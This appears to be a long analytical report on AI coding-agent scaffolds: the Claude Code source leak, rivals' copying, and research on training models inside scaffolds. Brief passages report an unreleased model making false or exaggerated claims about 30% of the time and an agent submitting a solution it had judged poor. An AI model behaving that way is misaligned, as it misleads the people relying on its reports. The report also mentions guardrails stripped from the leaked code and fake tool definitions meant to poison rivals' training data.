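Google was already using AlphaEvolve before outsiders knew it existed. According to Wong, it improved data-centre scheduling by 0.7%, cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%, changed the design of a Google AI chip, and sped up an important piece of AI software by 32%. Google DeepMind said in its May 2025 announcement that the scheduling improvement had been in production for more than a year, so some version of AlphaEvolve must have been producing useful results by spring 2024.

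Counting from then, outsiders took at least 16 months to match the circle packing. For at least the first twelve, they didn't know there was anything to rebuild, and for about the last four they worked from a published description. The early version may have been much weaker than the one in the paper, so the full 16 months shouldn't be treated as a lead over the same system. Still, the diffusion lag leaves out the private period, which was probably at least three times as long as the public one.

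### Gold-medal mathematics with public models

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students compete to solve six problems that require full proofs. After the July 2025 contest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) also solved five, with models that were available to anyone.

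Their system has no tools at all, so it would not meet de Macedo's strict definition of a scaffold. It is a loop with carefully written prompts:

1. The model writes a proof, with instructions to value rigour over simply finding an answer.
2. The model reviews and improves its own work. This matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request, and nearly always used them all on the first attempt. A second request gives it room to continue.
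3. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a verifier. It checks each step and lists critical errors, which break the proof, and justification gaps, where the argument is incomplete.
4. An optional review removes false complaints from the list.
5. The model corrects the proof, and the system returns to the verification step.

The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks. If the verifier had a 60% chance of noticing a fatal error on each check, and the checks were independent, a flawed proof would pass all five with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The real protection is weaker because the same model performs every check and may miss the same error repeatedly, but repeating the check still makes an unreliable verifier much more useful.

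Huang and Yang solved five problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In an outside evaluation, the same models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when each wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the best. More attempts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data might have included the problems, but the other two models' training data did not.

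A second test makes the result more convincing. MathArena's evaluators ran the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a contest for university students held after Huang and Yang published their code. The system scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among the 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd.

Huang and Yang did not copy the companies' systems. They had been using their verifier since "well before IMO 2025", and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had given outsiders a design to follow. Secrecy could not have prevented the result, because the pair needed only public models and a general idea that researchers had discussed for years.

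Developers have since moved parts of this loop into the models. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training open Nemotron models for Olympiad problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 includes models trained to write proofs, verify them and check the verifier. Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, still uses separate subagents for writing, checking and revising, and extends the approach from contest problems to mathematical research.

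### How AI has cut the cost of rebuilding

Most of these rebuilds were small programs, while commercial coding agents can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Writing that much code once required a large team, but two projects in 2026 indicate how much AI has reduced the work. One of them involved the scaffold of a major commercial agent.

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to Rust, which can produce faster programs. This software manages sessions, tools, MCP connections and calls to the model. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes a rewrite of this size as impractical before AI agents.

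The other project was Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and that Claude Code depends on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Claude translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The table combines Sumner's account with details of the GitHub project from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) and *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026).

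| | Copilot's agent software | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 800,000 lines of new code | 535,496 lines of old code |
| Time taken | About 14.5 weeks | 11 days |
| People | One engineer led the work, spending about three weeks on it, with help from a team | One engineer directed and monitored the agents |
| AI bill | About $120,000 | About $165,000 |
| Estimate without AI | A whole team for one or two years | Three engineers for about a year |

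GitHub's project took longer partly because the company kept improving and releasing the product. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 sets of changes. GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but Jovanović points out that colleagues reviewed the code and built the connections to other programming languages.

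The engineers who led the projects estimated how much work the projects would have taken without AI, and nobody tested those estimates. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work. The basic result is hard to dispute, though. Bun's new version passed the full test suite on six platforms, and nobody removed any tests. Sumner found 19 cases where it broke something that had worked before, and the team fixed them all.

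The time saved matters more to a developer's lead than the money. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, three engineers doing the work by hand would cost $750,000, and Bun's AI bill was about 22% of that. The work took 11 days, only 3% of the year it was estimated to take by hand. A rival willing to spend a few hundred thousand dollars could write a very large scaffold in weeks if it knew exactly what to write.

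Both teams did know, because they had the original code. Claude translated Bun one file at a time, and reviewing agents compared each new file with the old one. The team also had more than 60,000 tests that showed what was still broken. Two days after the first full test run, the number of files with failing tests had fallen from 972 to 23. Someone rebuilding a closed agent has neither the files nor the tests. The developers of claw-code, a rewrite that followed the Claude Code leak, had an advantage because they had seen the original.

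According to Engineer's Codex, AI agents are well suited to rewriting existing software because the original program serves as the specification, although they tend to miss undocumented behaviour. Starting from scratch is harder because a team must decide what the program should do and how to tell whether it works. For a scaffold, that can mean running hundreds of tasks to find out whether a different error message helps the model.

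Outsiders can rebuild a product more easily when it has a detailed public interface. One engineer used Claude to build vinext, a replacement for the website-building software Next.js. According to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, the work took about a week and cost about $1,100, and the result covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface. The engineer had extensive documentation to work from, and Next.js is open source. A closed agent's hooks, plugins and file formats are similarly well documented, so rivals can rebuild them cheaply, but the rules that determine what text the model receives after a failed command usually aren't well documented.

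Suppose a rival needs two weeks to work out how a closed agent behaves, eight weeks to write its own version and four weeks to tune it, for a total of 14. If AI makes the writing ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls by about half, to 6.8 weeks, and investigation and tuning take up almost 90% of that time.

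## What did the Claude Code source leak change?

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, so outsiders who wanted to rebuild the agent no longer had to guess how it worked. The weights of the Claude models stayed private, which makes the leak a rare natural experiment on the effect of keeping only the scaffold secret. If that secrecy had been protecting a lead, rivals should have copied Claude Code faster after the leak, and Anthropic should have lost ground. By July, rivals had versions of several of its designs, though they could have learned about most of those designs in other ways. The share of professional developers using Claude Code at work more than doubled between January and the summer.

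### How the code got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which programmers download JavaScript software. Before a release, a program called a bundler combines the source files into a compact form that is very hard for people to read. The bundler can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compact version back to the original source. Companies normally leave source maps out of closed-source products.

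Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map, which APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* puts at 59.8 megabytes. According to Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline from a company that sells a competing agent, the map pointed to an unprotected archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive contained about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, found it and posted a link on X, and within hours thousands of people had copied the code.

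Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it exposed no customer data or credentials. Kilo relays a report that a known bug in Bun, which Anthropic owns, probably put the source map into the release. But Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, blamed a developer's mistake and ruled out a bug in the tools.

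### What the archive contained

The most widely discussed part was the memory system, which has three layers. The first is a short index that is always in the model's context. Each line is about 150 characters long and points to a file on one topic. These topic files are the second layer, and the agent opens one only when needed. The third is the transcripts of old sessions, which the agent can search for particular words but never loads whole. The agent doesn't store anything it can work out again from the project's code.

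The code also showed how Claude Code keeps subagents cheap. One kind starts with an exact copy of the main session's context, so the server can reuse the work it has already done on that text. Engineer's Codex concludes that starting five such subagents costs barely more than starting one.

Rivals could also read about features that Anthropic had not released. The code had 44 hidden feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off. One set controlled Kairos, an agent that runs in the background all day. Every few seconds, the scaffold prompts the model to act if anything is worth doing and otherwise stay quiet. At night, a process called autoDream merges duplicate memories and removes contradictions. Other flags covered voice commands, browser control and scheduled tasks. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* presented this look at Anthropic's product roadmap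 as the main news, because outsiders had reverse-engineered Claude Code before.

A few files contained internal test results. *Inside Claude Code* reports that one version of an unreleased model, code-named Capybara, made false or exaggerated claims roughly 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. The code could also insert fake tool definitions into requests, so that a rival who recorded the traffic to train a model would collect misleading data.

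The leak did not include the model's weights, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. It also left out the software on Anthropic's servers and, apparently, the tests. *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain* (galratner) quotes someone who had studied the code and counted "zero tests". Anthropic may still have tests, since companies usually leave them out of a release, but a rival would have had to write its own. The engineers who translated Bun, by contrast, relied on its existing tests to find what they had broken.

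Much of the leaked material was already accessible. Engineer's Codex notes that the npm package had always contained many of the prompts in readable form, and galratner describes a group that had spent months decoding the compact version of the code. The leak mainly saved people that work and gave them the original names and comments. Any effect on rivals should therefore be smaller than if the code had been completely hidden before.

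### The takedown notices

Anthropic had a smaller leak a year earlier. Nolan reports that in February 2025 an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code, which Anthropic later removed. Someone used code extracted from the package to build OpenAGI, a version that worked without a Claude login. In March 2025, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove copies. GitHub applied the notice to OpenAGI's whole network of 15 repositories, or project folders, including some not named in the notice (GitHub, 2025).

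The notice of 31 March 2026 followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. It named one repository and nearly 100 forks, but stated that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. Ars Technica reports that GitHub therefore took down the entire network of about 8,100 repositories. Many were legitimate copies of a public repository that Anthropic maintains. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one that contained no leaked code, only a developer's edit to a skill. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter on software engineering, called the takedown an abuse of the law.

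Cherny said that Anthropic had not meant its takedown to affect legitimate GitHub forks, and his colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the takedown to the original repository and the 96 forks it had listed.

By then, the notices could do little to contain the code. One person had removed its safety guardrails, unlocked its experimental features, and put a copy on IPFS, a file-sharing network with no central owner to receive a notice. Copyright may still have discouraged companies with more to lose, since a large developer that pasted leaked code into its own product would have risked a lawsuit from Anthropic.

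### claw-code

The best-known attempt to avoid the copyright problem was claw-code, created by the developer Sigrid Jin. By Jin's account, relayed in Claw Times, Jin learned of the leak at about four in the morning and ported Claude Code's core features to Python before sunrise. Jin used oh-my-codex, a tool that runs on OpenAI's Codex, so a coding agent from one of Anthropic's rivals wrote most or all of the imitation.

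Jin and others then began a Rust version. An early release had about 20,000 lines, making it around 4% as long as the original, and people could use it for real programming. According to the README in *claw code*, users need an API key, which lets a program call a company's model for a fee, and can't log in with a Claude subscription. So anyone who wanted to use Claude in claw-code still had to pay Anthropic.

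Barbaste and colleagues call claw-code a "self-described clean-room" project. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code builds a new program from it. Jin worked directly from the leaked code with an AI agent. Orosz thought copyright probably doesn't cover such a translation into another programming language, but no court had tested the question. Kilo also questions whether copyright protects all of the original code, because Cherny had said that Claude Code wrote all his recent contributions, and American law does not automatically give copyright to work produced by AI.

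claw-code's popularity was extraordinary. It reportedly gained 50,000 stars on GitHub in two hours, and GHTrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026) counted more than 193,000 in June. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, though. It shows that someone noticed a project, and it doesn't show that the person ever ran the program or that the program works well.

By June, *Claw Code*'s maintainers were telling people not to rely on it. Its README describes the project as "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch", and a copy posted by briteming (2026), *claw code*, says that AI agents maintain it without human intervention. Both direct readers to two other agents, LazyCodex and Gajae-Code. Some of what the developers learned may have gone into those projects, but within three months they had stopped trying to make the most famous copy of Claude Code compete with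 the original.

### What rivals shipped afterwards

Established companies could have used the leak more quietly, by studying the designs and writing their own code. The table lists designs visible in the leaked source and the rival products that had something similar by July 2026. Barbaste and colleagues read these products' source code that month, so some of the features may be older.

| Design in the leaked code | Similar feature in a rival | Could the rival have built it without the leak? |
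|---|---|---|
| Names of hook events | Codex, which had hooks by 27 March 2026 | Yes. Anthropic publishes the names for its users |
| Plan mode | Codex and Gemini CLI, by February 2026 | Yes. Both came before the leak |
| Always-on background agent (Kairos) | OpenClaw, before the leak | Yes. Engineer's Codex describes Kairos as Anthropic's response to OpenClaw |
| Edits that require an exact match | Mistral Vibe, mid-2026 | Yes. Users could already see how Claude Code's editing tool behaved |
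| Deferred tool loading | Codex, by July | Probably. The two designs search for tools differently |
| Running safe tool calls in parallel | OpenHands, by July | Probably. OpenHands uses a different method |
| Voice commands | Codex, by July | Probably. OpenAI already had voice features in ChatGPT |
| Prompt split into fixed and changing parts | OpenHands, by July | Possibly. Anthropic's engineers had discussed the technique in public |
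| A model that approves or rejects commands | Codex, by July | Possibly. The idea is simple, but the leak showed the details |
| Memory that the agent tidies by itself (autoDream) | Codex, by July | Unclear. Anthropic had not released its version |

Similar features aren't proof of copying, as parallel tool calls show. Claude Code labels each tool as safe or unsafe to run alongside others. OpenHands tracks which resources each call will use, such as a particular file or terminal, and makes calls wait only if they need the same one. An engineer could have got the general idea from the leak, but the OpenHands method is more precise than the leaked one.

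If the leak had a real effect, it was most likely on memory, because the leak revealed an unreleased memory design and Codex's memory system was one of the parts that grew in the following quarter. But Barbaste and colleagues say that no other scaffold has agent-maintained memory in the same form as Codex, so OpenAI did not simply reproduce Anthropic's design. Engineers at several companies had also been trying for years to give agents better memories.

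Rivals did not copy other parts of the code. In July, Barbaste and colleagues still listed subagents that share the main session's cached text as a distinctive strength of Claude Code, although Hermes does something related. This design saves money, and the leaked code showed exactly how it worked. Rivals may have needed more than three months to rebuild it, or they may have had other priorities.

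### Did copying speed up?

For eight of the nine features in the earlier table of release dates, a second developer released a version before the leak, with a median lag of 94 days. The ninth, persistent goals, spread within 70 days, but it first appeared in Codex, whose code was already open. The release dates therefore show how fast features spread before March, but are almost no evidence of the pace since then.

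The best evidence for the period after the leak is the comparison of source code between April and July. Of the seven designs that only one of the original eight scaffolds had in April, three apparently came from Claude Code: deferred tool loading, approval by a model, and parallel tool calls. All three had spread by July. Of the other four, only Mistral Vibe's file checkpoints appeared in more scaffolds, and those scaffolds were new to the sample and may already have had checkpoints in April. If checkpoints count as having spread, four designs picked at random from the seven would include all three from Claude Code about one time in nine (4 of 35 possible combinations). If checkpoints don't count, three designs picked at random would be the three from Claude Code one time in 35.

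Neither figure is strong evidence that the leak mattered, because the two groups already differed before it. The code for the other four designs had always been public, so rivals could already have copied them and mostly hadn't. Competitors also watched Claude Code more closely than any other product, with or without its source code.

At the earlier pace, half of all features gained a follower within 94 days. If that half-life reflects a constant rate, the chance that a given design gains a follower within 90 days is 1 − 2^(−90/94), or 48.5%. The chance that three independent designs all do so is 0.485³, or about 11%. Copying may have sped up after the leak, but three out of three could easily happen at the old pace. For all seven designs, the half-life was about 74 days if checkpoints count and 111 days if they don't, so the overall pace may not have changed.

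Also, the earlier pace comes from changelogs and the later one from source code, so the two are only roughly comparable. Comparisons of internal designs from before March can't include Claude Code, because outsiders couldn't read its original code.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe how the same months would have gone without the leak. AI agents were writing more and more of these companies' code in 2026, which could have made copying faster anyway. A good control would be a similar scaffold that stayed secret, but outsiders can't read a secret scaffold to check how much of it rivals have copied. A single leak can still reveal a very large effect. If Claude Code's secrecy had been holding back the whole industry, close copies of its internal designs should have appeared across rival products that spring, and they did not. But a speed-up of a few weeks could have left no clear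 trace.

The leaked code also went out of date quickly. By July, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206, 118 version numbers after the leaked release. A rival that copied all of the March code would by then have had an old product and no source code for the later changes.

### Claude Code's position by late 2026

Claude Code did not lose its place in the market after the leak. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, surveyed professional developers and found that 18% used Claude Code at work in January and about 39% in May to July. In the United States, the share reached 47%. Most of the new users probably already used AI tools. In the January survey, 90% of developers regularly used at least one at work, so if the two surveys are comparable, the other 10% could account for at most 10 points of the 21-point rise.

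Public code on GitHub shows a similar trend. Amplifying (2026), which tracks work that agents have signed, attributed 77% of it to Claude Code in late August. By 1 December, that share had risen to 83%, and the total had grown from 136 million items to 226 million. These figures imply that Claude Code produced about 92% of the items added in between. However, the index exaggerates Claude Code's dominance because it counts Codex's work in pull requests, which are proposals that can bundle many changes. It also omits unsigned work.

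Commentators disagreed about how much the leak helped Anthropic's competitors. Axios wrote that it gave every competitor "a free engineering education". Noles (2026), in *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, thought the memory design would interest competitors most, since it addressed the hard problem of keeping an agent reliable over long jobs. Others argued that Anthropic's lead had never depended on the scaffold, and that customers came for the Claude models, the brand or the pace of improvement.

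The adoption figures favour the second view about the commercial lead. Hundreds of thousands of people could have run or adapted Anthropic's code, yet developers kept moving to the official product. But Anthropic also released much stronger models during those months, which could have hidden a loss caused by better rival scaffolds. JetBrains reported that Codex was "rapidly catching up" in the summer, which could be because OpenAI learned from the leak or simply because it had a good product.

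Popularity is also a poor guide to what an agent can do. In the autumn benchmarks, Claude Code added at most a few points over the best alternative scaffold for the same model, and sometimes did worse. No comparable tests exist from before March, so it is impossible to tell whether Claude Code once had a larger advantage that the leak helped to remove. Both lessons could be partly right, because rivals may have learned a lot about building agents without gaining what customers were paying Anthropic for.

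### Open and closed scaffolds

OpenAI had already chosen to publish its scaffold when Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's. It released Codex CLI in April 2025 under a licence that lets anyone reuse the code. Noles argues that a company that publishes its scaffold is relying on its model, speed and access to customers to compete, while a company that hides its scaffold considers it part of its advantage. But OpenAI still keeps its server software private, including the part that produces encrypted summaries of long sessions.

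Anthropic tried to get some of the benefits of openness without publishing the source by offering an Agent SDK, which lets other programmers build on Claude Code's tools, agent loop and context management. Engineer's Codex found that the SDK reveals almost nothing about how these work inside. Anthropic could easily have published the code after the leak, but it continued to distribute Claude Code in compiled form, which suggests that the leak did not convince the company that secrecy was pointless.

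Google built Gemini CLI as an open-source project, which attracted about 105,000 stars on GitHub. In May 2026, about seven weeks after the leak, it announced a transition to the closed-source Antigravity CLI. On 18 June it ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers, while business customers kept access. Barbaste and colleagues interpret the move to closed source as a sign that scaffolds had become strategically important. There is no evidence that the leak influenced the decision, and Google may have wanted a single product line more than it wanted secrecy.

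The three companies therefore disagreed about the value of a secret scaffold even after Claude Code's source leaked. OpenAI may have had less to lose from publishing its scaffold, because it had trained a model to work with it. In October 2025, it said it had trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for the open-source agent behind Codex CLI. Anyone can copy that agent's code, but a rival that runs it with a different model may get worse results.

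## What does a copied scaffold lack?

A developer that copies a rival's scaffold gets the code, but not the model trained to work with it, the records of how customers use it, or early access to the rival's next model. If the scaffold depends heavily on that model, a copy could perform much worse than the original, and the original developer would keep its lead even after a leak. Tests from 2026 showed that small models can do much worse outside the scaffold they trained in, but that leading commercial models do about as well in other people's scaffolds as in their own.

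### How a model comes to rely on its scaffold

Co-training means training a model inside the scaffold that customers will use, so that each fits the other. It usually involves reinforcement learning and works roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug, along with the scaffold's real tools.
2. The model makes several attempts. In each one it writes tool requests in the format the scaffold accepts and reads the scaffold's output and error messages.
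3. Hidden tests score each attempt, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The training algorithm makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
5. The cycle repeats over many tasks. Engineers also change the scaffold where the logs show the model struggling.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, give the formula for a common version of step 4. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages the actions in that attempt. The advantage is (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *r* is the attempt's score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

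The algorithm can't separate good programming from skilful use of a particular tool. Suppose four attempts to fix a bug succeed in scaffold A and four attempts to fix the same bug fail in scaffold B. If the developer compares all eight together, every action in A gets an advantage of +1 and every action in B gets −1. The model may learn a better way to fix the bug, but it also learns to write requests the way A requires.

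### The Codex models

OpenAI has documented its co-training more openly than most companies. Willison's *22nd February 2026* (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer, who wrote that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness" and that OpenAI also shapes the harness around the model.

The clearest example is the format for editing files. To change `days = 28` to `days = 29`, a Codex model writes a patch, which marks the old line with a minus sign and the new line with a plus sign. Claude models learned string replacement instead, in which they quote the old text and supply the new text separately. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for outside developers, strongly recommends OpenAI's exact patch tool because the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format". Developers normally have to describe a tool's inputs to the model, but according to OpenAI's *Apply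 Patch*, they can leave this out for the patch tool because the model can already write patches in that format.

Cursor engineers Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can each use the other's format, but they spend more tokens on reasoning and make more mistakes when they do. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it learned in training.

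Compaction has also become part of training. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to keep working across several context windows by compacting its own history. OpenAI also trained the model on tasks meant to make it work better in Codex CLI, and recommended using the Codex models only in Codex or similar environments.

A prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another. *Future-Proof Coding Agents* (Chen and Fioca, 2025), a talk by two OpenAI employees, describes developers who reused prompts written for other models in their GPT-5 agents. The prompts told the agent to inspect every file before editing. GPT-5 had already learned to gather information, so it spent a long time on unnecessary reading until the developers cut the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex guide tells developers to remove requests for an opening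 plan or progress updates, because these requests can make the model stop before it has finished.

But these examples also show how a rival can get around the problem. OpenAI publishes the patch tool and recommends its open-source agent as a model to follow. Chen and Fioca helped Cursor keep its own scaffold and adapt it to a Codex model. According to ZenML's summary of that work, Cursor renamed and redefined its tools to resemble command-line programs that appeared in the model's training.

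### Could the fit protect a lead?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a copied scaffold could lack the benefits of being developed together with its model. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, and only Anthropic has full access to the Claude models. The model and scaffold could keep improving together in a way that outsiders can't easily match, because training a foundation model from scratch around someone else's scaffold would cost too much. They say their analysis of Claude Code's strong results does not prove that training the two together caused those results.

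If a scaffold works well only with one model, stealing either one alone does less damage, because a thief needs both to get the full benefit. But a single leak of a scaffold that works well with any model could improve many companies' agents at once.

The argument has two weak points. First, a rival could take a model it already has and train it further inside the copied scaffold, which is how Le and colleagues trained theirs. Second, Anthropic sells access to its models, so a claw-code user who pays for Claude gets a model with whatever training Anthropic gave it for Claude Code. The fit between model and scaffold therefore mainly hinders a competing developer that wants to use the scaffold with its own model.

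### Models outside their home scaffolds

If co-training gave commercial models a large advantage, they should do clearly better in their developers' own scaffolds than in others. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, looked for this effect by measuring time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete in about half of its attempts. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a very simple loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a general scaffold in which subagents suggest and rate each action.

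METR repeatedly resampled the results to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The developers' scaffolds may have performed worse because they are designed for use with a person involved. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. METR also used ordinary GPT-5, not the version OpenAI had trained for Codex. METR doubted that the Codex version would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller improvement could matter a lot.

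The difference was larger on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in April 2026, where outsiders' scaffolds scored higher. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% in ForgeCode, an open-source scaffold. Leaderboard entrants have a reason to tune their scaffolds for the benchmark's tasks, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. Still, outsiders got much better scores from the same model, even though Anthropic controls both the model and Claude Code. The autumn tests described earlier also showed no consistent advantage for the companies' own scaffolds.

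Experiments with small models give stronger evidence that training can tie a model to a scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) developed a model and scaffold together, then tested the model in a different scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing problems. The original model solved 34.7%. After supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example runs, it solved 24.7%. The trained model solved 35.0% in the scaffold developed alongside it.

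Much of that difference came from attempts that the trained model ended without submitting any change to the code, which happened 155 times in mini-SWE-agent and 64 times in its own scaffold. The model may have been able to fix many of these bugs but unable to finish the job in an unfamiliar scaffold. An engineer who read the logs would notice this quickly.

Other training methods seem to carry over better to new scaffolds. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several related versions of a scaffold. The model scored higher than those trained by competing methods, even in Claude Code and OpenClaw, which it had not used in training, though it did best in the scaffold it was trained on.

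Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in four scaffolds at once. Its average success rate in those scaffolds rose by less than one percentage point, and they found no clear improvement in a fifth scaffold left out of training. The choice of scaffold mattered much more, with average success rates of 2.1% in Aider and 9.3% in OpenHands. The study is a poor guide to leading models because these rates are so low, but it does show that training a model in a scaffold doesn't guarantee that the model will work well in it.

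Some models also depend less on the scaffold than others. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one of six scaffolds, but only 5 in all six. GLM-4.7-F solved only 62 tasks in at least one scaffold, but 15 in all six. A developer that wants its model to work in customers' own agents has a reason to prefer this greater consistency across scaffolds. Le and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K3 deliberately varied the scaffold during training.

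### Scaffolds that work with other models

For a rival that wants to use its own model, the more relevant test keeps the scaffold and changes the model. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, using a scaffold that AI agents had developed automatically.

The experiment used GPT-5.4 throughout and started with a scaffold whose only tool was a command line. In each round, one agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, another analysed the failures, and a third edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. If the next round's results didn't support an edit, the system reversed it. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9% with the same model.

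Lin and colleagues then used the finished scaffold, unchanged, with models from three other families. Compared with the original command-line scaffold, success rates rose by 10.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Including GPT, the scaffold helped four model families.

They also added each part of the finished scaffold to the original one separately, to find out where the improvement came from:

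| Scaffold | Success rate | Change from original, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with only a command line | 69.7% | – |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| Complete new scaffold | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The memory contained 12 lessons about situations that had caused failures. The main new tool was a 1,364-line version of the command line that showed the agent relevant requirements from nearby files. The middleware, which is code that runs between the model's actions, made the agent check its work before finishing. The system prompt contained 79 lines of general advice, much of which relied on the other parts.

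The three helpful parts add a total of 11.1 points when used separately but only 7.3 in the complete scaffold, so they partly duplicate or interfere with each other. On the hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with memory alone, ten points more than with the complete scaffold, in which several parts made it repeat the same checks. A rival that copied the whole scaffold would have the same problem.

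The results also suggest that the system prompt, the easiest part of a scaffold to copy, may be the least useful. Anyone who inspects a coding agent's traffic can read its prompt, but the prompt by itself made this agent worse. The memory, tools and middleware helped, and a source-code leak exposes that kind of material.

Other teams have run similar transfer tests. *HarnessCompass* (2026) developed a scaffold with GPT-5.4 and tested it on Claude. *MemoHarness* (2026) used GPT-5.3-Codex to find a scaffold for six other models. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) used several open-weight models to build scaffolds for finding and fixing security flaws, then swapped the scaffolds between models. The table shows how each scaffold changed the success rate of a model it was not designed for, compared with that model's starting scaffold.

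| Source | Scaffold designed with | Used with | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Three models from other families | +5.1 to +10.1 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.8 |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Six other models | +3.8 to +23.3 |
| *Reinforcement Building* | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | +24.5 |
| *Reinforcement Building* | Gemma-4-31B | Nemotron-3.5 | −3.0 |
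| *Reinforcement Building* | Muse-Glimmer-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | −12.2 |

Most of the transfers helped, but the comparison favors copying because several of the starting scaffolds were very basic. A company with a good scaffold of its own would gain less from copying another. *Reinforcement Building* also shows the benefit of designing a scaffold with the model that will use it. Gemma-4-31B gained 24.5 points from the scaffold designed with Muse-Glimmer and 32.2 from its own, so copying gave it about three-quarters of the benefit.

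The remaining quarter may not take much work to get. *Reinforcement Building* needed only a few hundred practice runs to design a scaffold for a new model. Human engineers have also made progress. Barbaste and colleagues found that scaffolds for many providers can match most of the optimisations in the model developers' own products. Some of the necessary knowledge is public. According to Dai, Pi's code includes a 2,998-line program that generates its catalogue of model quirks, with about fifteen compatibility settings for a single message format.

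### Usage data and early access

A copied scaffold also comes without the evidence that shaped it. Cursor tests different versions of its scaffold on real users and measures the "keep rate", the share of the agent's code that is still in a project after a fixed time. It also has a language model read users' replies for signs that they are satisfied, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfied, such as pasting in an error message.

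These tests can save a company from wasting money on ideas that sound good but don't help. Heule and Katz tried a more expensive model for summarising long sessions and found it made almost no difference. A rival that copied Cursor's scaffold would get the cheaper summariser without knowing that Cursor had tested the alternative, and might pay to run the same experiment. It would also lack Cursor's records of how often each model normally makes mistakes with each tool, which help engineers tell a new bug from ordinary errors.

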